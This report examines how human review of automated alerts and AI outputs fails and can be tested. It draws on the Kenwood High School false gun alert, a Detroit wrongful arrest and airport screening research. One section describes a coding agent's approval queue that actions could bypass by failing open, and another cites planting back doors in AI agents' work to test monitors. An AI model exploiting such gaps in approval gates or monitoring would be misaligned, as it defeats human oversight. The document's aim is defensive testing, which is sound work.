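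They fairly describe the first two minutes. The designers expected false alarms and relied on people to reject them, which people did. But the county reviewed alerts to avoid sending police after harmless students, and in this case it sent them. Whether the process worked depends on whether we take it to end with the cancellation or with the police response. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would include the principal, the officers and the text messages in the system, and by that standard the system failed to respond to the county's own reasons for having reviewers.

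Saying that a system worked "as designed" is also a weak defence if the design contributed to the mistake. The inspector general found that the way alerts appeared on a phone could hide a cancellation, and that school procedures allowed staff to pass a cancelled alert to the police as a possible active threat. The school system replied that the report affirmed its own account. It also agreed to adopt the recommendations and retrained all its administrators.

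The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which reacts to objects and does not factor in race. Allen's grandfather still believes bias played a part. He also questioned whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen, who is Black, and his teammates had been white. Examining the software cannot settle that question, because the principal decided to report the alert after the software had issued it.

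### When a copy for awareness becomes a reason to act

At Kenwood, the alert and its cancellation were separate messages, so someone could read and forward the first without seeing the second. *Omnilert*, a page on the case by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert. A screenshot doesn't change when the alert is cancelled, so everyone who received it would have seen what looked like a live threat. By the time the first officer responded, the report was of a suspicious person with a weapon, with no sign in the published timeline that it came from a machine or that three people had rejected the alert.

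The school system had sent the principal the alert only "for awareness purposes", and administrators with concerns were supposed to contact the central safety office. But it is hard to see how a principal could be aware of a possible gunman outside the school and do nothing. An organisation that sends people an alarming message but does not want them to act on it needs to tell them who is deciding and what has been decided so far.

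According to WMAR, the inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. Its staff could cancel an alert in their own software, but that did not recall officers already responding to a phone call.

The inspector general recommended that the safety office reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that executive staff and police train twice a year. Fewer recipients would mean fewer ways for a cancelled alert to reach the police. The app would at least give everyone the same view. Training alone is the weakest of these remedies, because it relies on a worried person remembering the procedure when they think they see a gun.

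The Lawyers' Committee proposes changes closer to the police response. Cancellations would appear automatically in the dispatch system, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers would learn that a call had started with an AI alert. Dispatch is a better place for a check because many routes to an armed response pass through it. A check there would have worked at Kenwood only if the resource officer's call to the precinct also went through the dispatch system.

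Another option would be to hold the awareness copies until the reviewers had decided. With a two-minute delay, the principal would have received an alert already marked as cancelled, but in a real attack a principal could use those two minutes to lock the doors. A school also should not forbid staff to call the police without a validated alert, because the software can miss a gun completely. A lawsuit filed in May 2026 alleges that Omnilert missed a gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

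The four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The students want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has yet ruled on their allegations.

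### A face-recognition lead in Detroit

A warning about how to use a machine's output can get lost in much the same way as a cancellation. In October 2018, a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's video through face-recognition software, which produced an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. The report they sent to Detroit police warned in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest.

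A detective then showed a security contractor for the shop a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's. She had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams, and the police obtained a warrant. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times that June. Williams told her that he held the still next to his face during questioning, and that one detective said the computer must have got it wrong. The police kept him in custody until that evening anyway. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks after the arrest.

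The line-up added very little independent information as a second check, because the contractor was comparing photographs with the same video that the software had used. Her choice nevertheless made a lead look like an eyewitness identification. The warning in capital letters had no effect because the next step could go ahead without anyone showing that they had followed it.

Green uses this arrest as an example of misplaced blame. In June 2024, Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to change its rules. Police there may no longer arrest someone on a face-recognition match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence connecting the person to the crime. Police can still break these rules, but a supervisor can check a warrant request for the independent evidence. Nobody could have told from the earlier file whether the detective had taken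 the warning seriously.

### How to audit an approval step in software

Unlike schools and police forces, software designers can make an action impossible until somebody approves it. But they can mistakenly believe they have done this, as Stephanie Jarmak found when auditing the approval queue in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. The queue was supposed to let an AI agent prepare an action but block its execution until a person approved it.

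Jarmak's audit found that actions could bypass the queue. Some scripts went ahead without approval when a required component was missing, which engineers call failing open. Commands could also run without the validation that the queue was meant to enforce, which weakened the link between the proposal a person had reviewed and the command that ran. A second safeguard, meant to block code changes until somebody had reproduced the fault, stopped working when one program was missing from the computer. These are one engineer's systems, so they do not show how common such failures are. But the queue was cautiously designed, and reading a description of it would not have revealed the problem.

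Jarmak therefore recommends testing an approval step by trying to make it fail. The auditor should work in an isolated copy of the system, since a failed test will otherwise carry out the very action that the reviewer refused. Suppose an agent at the college asks permission to delete 40 old files from a shared folder. The tests might look like this:

| What the auditor does | What should happen |
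|---|---|
| Rejects the request, then tries to delete the files through another script, a scheduled job or a direct command | The files remain |
| Switches off the validation step or removes a program that the queue needs | Nothing runs |
| Leaves the request unanswered until it expires | The files remain |
| Approves the request, then cancels it before it runs | The files remain |
| Approves the request, then adds a file to the list | The system asks for approval again |
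| Uses last week's approval for today's request | The system refuses |

After each test, the auditor should check the folder as well as the log, because a log can contain the word "rejected" even though the files are gone. The auditor should also run the tests from the reviewer's ordinary account, because an administrator may be able to stop a deletion that the reviewer cannot.

Checking that the approved action is the one carried out can be hard, because the reviewer may see a summary, such as "delete 40 old files", while a script builds the real command separately. One protection is a digest, a short code calculated from a file or command that will almost certainly change if anything in the original changes. The system records the digest of what the reviewer approved, recalculates it just before execution, and stops if the two differ.

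A digest protects only what it covers. If the approved command is to delete everything in a folder, and a lecturer moves this year's exam results there after the approval, the command and its digest will stay the same but the exam results will be deleted too. To prevent this, the digest would also have to cover the list of files and their contents. But requiring fresh approval for every trivial change would produce more prompts, and users already approve most prompts. Jarmak asks for a new review when a modification changes what the approval authorised. By that rule, adding a 41st file to the deletion needs new approval, but correcting a spelling in the agent's note about it does not.

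Rejections can also arrive too late. If the agent keeps working while it waits for an answer, it may already have emptied the backup folder, assuming the deletion would go ahead. Pausing everything would prevent that, but one doubtful request could then hold up a lot of harmless work. Jarmak wants designers to specify in advance what pauses, which actions the agent may not take in the meantime, and what allows it to resume.

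If an approval step passes every test, that proves a rejection works, but not that the reviewer ever considers rejecting anything. Jarmak distinguishes mechanical gates, which block an action until some condition holds, from attentional gates, which present evidence to a person for a decision. The Kenwood reviewers paid attention to the alert, but no mechanism connected their decision to the police. An instruction in an agent's memory to ask before deleting files is neither kind of gate, because the agent can still delete them without asking.

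Baltimore County could have run the rejection test as a tabletop exercise before it started using Omnilert. Staff would have cancelled an imaginary alert, then asked each of the 15 recipients what they could still do with their copy. If a principal had answered "call the resource officer," staff would have found the route that the real alert later took. They would then have asked whether anyone at the precinct could see that the alert was cancelled.

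## Testing whether reviewers are really judging

An approval step that can stop an action is useful only if the reviewer rejects the right actions. One way to test this is to mix unannounced cases with known answers into the reviewer's real work. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's real bag. The screener sees a single picture and judges it as usual. If she reports the weapon, the system immediately tells her it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake weapons. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass an X-ray image test before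 they go back to work.

The score is good evidence only if the fakes look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from their own airport, and about 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags. A screener could therefore do well on trays by learning to recognise bad fakes, so her score on bags is better evidence.

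A good score also depends on how hard the test is. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, so the tests or the screeners were probably very different from those that produced the 88% hit rate.

### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In real baggage checks and cancer screening, well below 1% of cases contain a target, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

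When searchers expect to find nothing, they may give up sooner, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or look less often at things that resemble one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for common or rare targets, and attributed misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some obvious remedies that have failed. Making people wait before they answered did not solve the problem, which suggests that a minimum dwell time may not fix careless review. Showing searchers which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at did not help either.

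Seeding worked better in a study by Becker and colleagues, who had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one picture in ten. They then added 50 trials with feedback, either scattered through the session or in one batch. With both arrangements, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures and searched about a quarter of a second longer before deciding there was no T. False alarms stayed rare, whereas in Wolfe's earlier work, bursts of frequent targets reduced misses but increased false alarms, perhaps because his targets were harder to tell from harmless objects.

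However, when students searched for both Ts and Os, seeding helped most with whichever letter appeared more often in the seeds. A college that seeded only rifles might therefore do little to help its operator spot pistols. Becker and colleagues concluded that seeds help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the effect.

Seeding therefore changes the behaviour it measures. At the invented college, nine of the operator's 109 alerts showed real guns. If the college adds ten seeded guns, the share of alerts that show a gun rises from 8% to 16% (19 ÷ 119), which gives her a reason to take each alert more seriously. Her score measures how she works while the tests continue, and she may become less careful if they stop.

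### How many seeds are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 20 planted errors out of 20. If her true catch rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is p multiplied by itself 20 times. We can find the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

p²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.86

If a reviewer catches all 20 test cases, the result supports a true catch rate of at least 86%, at 95% confidence, because a reviewer with a lower rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. If she misses one of the 20, the figure drops to about 78%. To support a rate of at least 95%, she would have to catch 59 out of 59, and for 99% she would need 299 out of 299.

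These figures are valid only if the seeds are as hard to catch as real errors and she cannot tell the two apart. They also leave out her wrong rejections, which the organisation has to count.

### Planted errors in the work of AI systems

Errors planted to test reviewers are hard to make well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in ten research papers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models caught them immediately. Making harder ones meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Omissions are worth testing for because a reviewer who reads an AI summary cannot see what it left out.

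A seeded test can also record what the reviewer checked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in short financial reports and counted how many lines of the companies' accounts the reviewer looked up. The reviewer was an AI model, so the results aren't evidence about people, but the same count would distinguish a person who checked and missed the error from one who never looked. Partway through, the researchers found that lookups for three companies were failing because of a stray character in their names. An employer who missed a fault like that could blame a reviewer for not checking something she had tried to check.

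The evidence on people is less encouraging. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in its field. It cites a test in which ten experts accepted deceptive threat reports at the same rate as authentic ones. Most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so we know much less about oversight in everyday work.

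*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the work of AI agents at the companies that develop them. The score would be the share of flaws that neither the automatic monitors nor the human staff caught. The test has to cover monitors and reviewers together because less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. If monitors sent 30% of the flaws to reviewers, who caught 90% of those, the reviewers would look excellent even though the company had caught only 27% of the flaws.

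### Answering before the machine does

In ordinary cases nobody knows the right answer in advance, but an organisation can still record the reviewer's judgment before showing her the machine's recommendation.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, while others had to commit to provisional answers first. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over each case. Their provisional answers gave clear evidence of their own judgement, but they rarely changed them when the AI disagreed. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, they missed some useful advice.

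Doctors in a later trial were more flexible. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a chatbot. The doctors scored 85% on average if they consulted it first, 82% if they answered before consulting it, and 75% without it. The difference between the first two scores could easily be chance, but those who consulted it first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among the doctors who answered first, the chatbot raised the score for those decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, which the researchers could count only because they had a record of the first answers.

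For numerical estimates, two answers also reveal how far the machine moved the person:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (machine's answer − first answer)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees a machine's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the machine's estimate a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average weight of 0.51 among pathology experts, and the machine's influence was stronger under time pressure. A weight of 0.5 could come from careful reconsideration or from splitting the difference, so it measures the machine's influence but not the expert's reasoning. Asking for a confidence rating helps a little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's.

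A reviewer who knows she will see the machine's answer after entering her own may type anything just to get to it. Alerts pose a harder problem because the operator at the college sees a picture only if the software has flagged it, so she would know it had detected something even if the label "long gun" were hidden. The college could mix in some pictures that the software had not flagged, which would also give her a chance to find a gun it had missed.

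### Reasons for agreeing

Many systems require reviewers to give a reason only when they override the machine, which makes agreement the quickest way to clear a queue. Requiring a reason for agreement too removes that incentive and gives investigators a written explanation to examine when the machine turns out to have been wrong.

There seems to be no published trial of whether requiring reviewers to write down their reasons improves decisions. The obvious danger is that they will write boilerplate, such as "reviewed and agreed". An organisation could test for this by giving a colleague ten cases and their ten reasons, shuffled, to match up. Guessing would give one correct match on average, so if the colleague also gets about one right, the reasons contain almost nothing specific to each case.

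A language model can now write a reason full of details from the file, so successfully matching a reason to its case proves only that the reason fits. Planted errors are a better check on honesty. For example, if a reviewer approves a planted overdose and writes that she compared the dose with the patient's weight, but the file contains no weight, her reason must be false.

### Read-back, and pointing and calling

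Pilots repeat the key parts of an air traffic controller's instruction instead of just saying "OK", and the controller listens and corrects any mistake. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a controller told flight CCA118 to turn right to heading 330, and the pilot read back "30" and gave the flight number as 1118. The controller could not have detected either error if the pilot had only said "roger".

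*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of radio traffic from an American control centre. Pilots read back nine of 1,169 instructions incorrectly, and controllers corrected seven of them. In other studies, controllers often failed to correct the errors. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites research at control towers in which 40% of wrong read-backs went uncorrected, and a later study of approach control in which 92% did, though it used different methods. Few of these errors led to danger. Chen, Kopald and colleagues estimate that an unauthorised aircraft ended up on a runway once for every 163,000 uncorrected errors.

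Software can now compare the two messages, as in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026). If it always raised the alarm first, controllers might stop listening. Retired controllers who advised Chen and colleagues liked the idea of a short wait to give the controller a chance to correct the pilot first. The wait would also produce a record of how often controllers caught errors by themselves.

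A correct read-back is strong evidence that the pilot heard the number, but weaker evidence that he understood the instruction or will follow it. An incorrect read-back may be only a slip of the tongue.

Japanese railway workers similarly point at objects and call out what they see. A driver who sees a speed sign, for example, points at it and says, "Limit 65 Distance 500." In a 1994 test by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, reported by The Japan Times (2008), workers doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions without any special precautions and 0.38 when they pointed and called. In a later experiment with 20 people, *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* found that the technique made people faster but no more accurate when they had to switch between rules. It concluded that the technique was especially useful when the right response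 depended on the content of the signal. Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013), in *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, ran five experiments to test possible explanations, including that pointing makes the eyes move to the object faster.

The engineering society IEEE EMBS observes that a supervisor can easily see whether a worker has made the check. However, the supervisor sees only the gesture. In *Pointing and Calling*, a former conductor admits thinking during training that the actions were just for show. Soon after starting to work alone, the conductor skipped the call and gave the departure signal a minute early. Pointing and calling can evidently be an empty gesture for one worker and a real safeguard for another, or for the same worker a few months later. A sound recording of the call would at least preserve what colour a driver thought the signal was.

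### A second reviewer who cannot see the first answer

An organisation can give a sample of finished cases to a second reviewer and compare the two decisions. She must not see the first reviewer's decision, because she may follow it. Telling her to ignore it may not be enough. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the chatbot received the doctor's answers along with an instruction to analyse the case independently first. Its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. People may be better at ignoring what they have read, but withholding the first decision is safer. The machine's recommendation should also be hidden from the second reviewer, since otherwise both reviewers may copy the same mistake.

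Reviewers can agree often without judging the alerts. If two people each accept 95% of alerts at random, they will give the same answer about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Statisticians therefore use measures such as kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Careful reviewers can also disagree. Fogliato and colleagues picked difficult X-rays that 10 to 13 expert radiologists had already read independently, and the radiologists' kappa was only 0.44.

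Becker and colleagues report that research is mixed on whether two searchers miss fewer rare targets than one. A blind second review gives more useful evidence when the second person has more time or better information than the first. For example, the college could let a second operator watch the whole video the next day.

### What a useful record would hold

None of these methods helps an investigator if nobody keeps the results. For the man in the college car park, a useful record might look like this:

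| Part of the record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown | The still image itself, with no label or score | Whether she could have recognised the object |
| Evidence opened | Live video from a second camera, for nine seconds | Whether she looked beyond the alert |
| Order of events | Her own answer, then the machine's label, then her decision | Whether she formed a view before seeing the label |
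| Options available | Validate, cancel or ask a colleague; police message on hold | Whether she could have changed the outcome |
| Reason given | "Tripod with three legs, man in surveyor's vest" | Whether her answer concerned this case |
| Action taken | Alert cancelled; dispatcher received nothing | Whether her decision took effect |
| Later correction | Guard spoke to the surveyor at 15:20 | Whether she was right |

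Organisations often neglect the last row. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording each defect in an AI system's work, how serious it was, and whether somebody found it during review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use. It also recommends recording the kind of human review and how much AI systems helped with it. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a similar chain of records, which they call decision–action lineage, running from the source data to the effects of the action.

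An operator can open a video without watching it, and even a full record leaves some doubt about what she was thinking. The record would still expose what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight". An operator who never opened anything, gave the same reason every time and missed the planted guns would struggle to claim that she had judged each alert.

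### Cost, delay and surveillance

Seeded tests take fairly little reviewer time once somebody has made good ones. At 30 seconds each, 59 seeds take about half an hour. Giving one case in twenty to a second reviewer adds roughly 5% to total review time, or more if that person looks more carefully.

Delay is a stronger objection. The doctors who answered before consulting the chatbot took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. The difference was not significant overall, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute matters little when reading a mammogram but could be too long when responding to an incoming missile. Where there is no time for a person to answer first, it is more honest to say that people exercise their control beforehand, and to test whether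 they do.

Reviewers may also resent having an employer log every file they open. Surveillance does not reliably solve the problem either. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their searching overall but did not stop them from missing more targets when targets were rare. Punishing every missed gun could also teach an operator to validate everything.

An employer can tell staff that it runs tests without saying when, limit how long it keeps the logs, and use the results to examine the system before blaming anyone. Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated how often screeners across an airport missed each fake weapon over a year. If nearly everyone misses the same weapon, its image is probably hard to read, and retraining one screener who missed it will not help.

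### Tests in live operations

A fake gun in an X-ray image delays an airport checkpoint by a few seconds, but a fake gun alert at a college could bring armed police, and a fake target on a military list could lead to a real strike. Before planting fake alerts, the organisation would have to make it impossible for them to trigger the action, and test that safeguard as carefully as it tests whether a reviewer's rejection stops the action. It would also have to keep fake alerts away from people who receive alerts only for awareness. At Kenwood High School, one such person brought in the police after reviewers had cancelled the alert.

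Even a perfect block would leave two dangers. A reviewer who is studying a fake target is not studying a real one, which is a good reason not to plant fake targets in a busy operation at all. A reviewer who expects tests may also wonder whether a real emergency is another test, though this matters less if she has to respond the same way to both and learns which it was only afterwards.

For military targeting, it is safer to use old cases in an exercise. Officers could review a list that includes some schools and clinics that an outdated database describes as military buildings, using their usual screens and time limits. They would know it was an exercise and would probably try harder than usual, so a good result would show what they can do rather than what they normally do. A bad result would be easier to interpret, because if officers trying their best could not recognise a school from its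 file, their commanders would have no grounds for relying on them to do it in a war.
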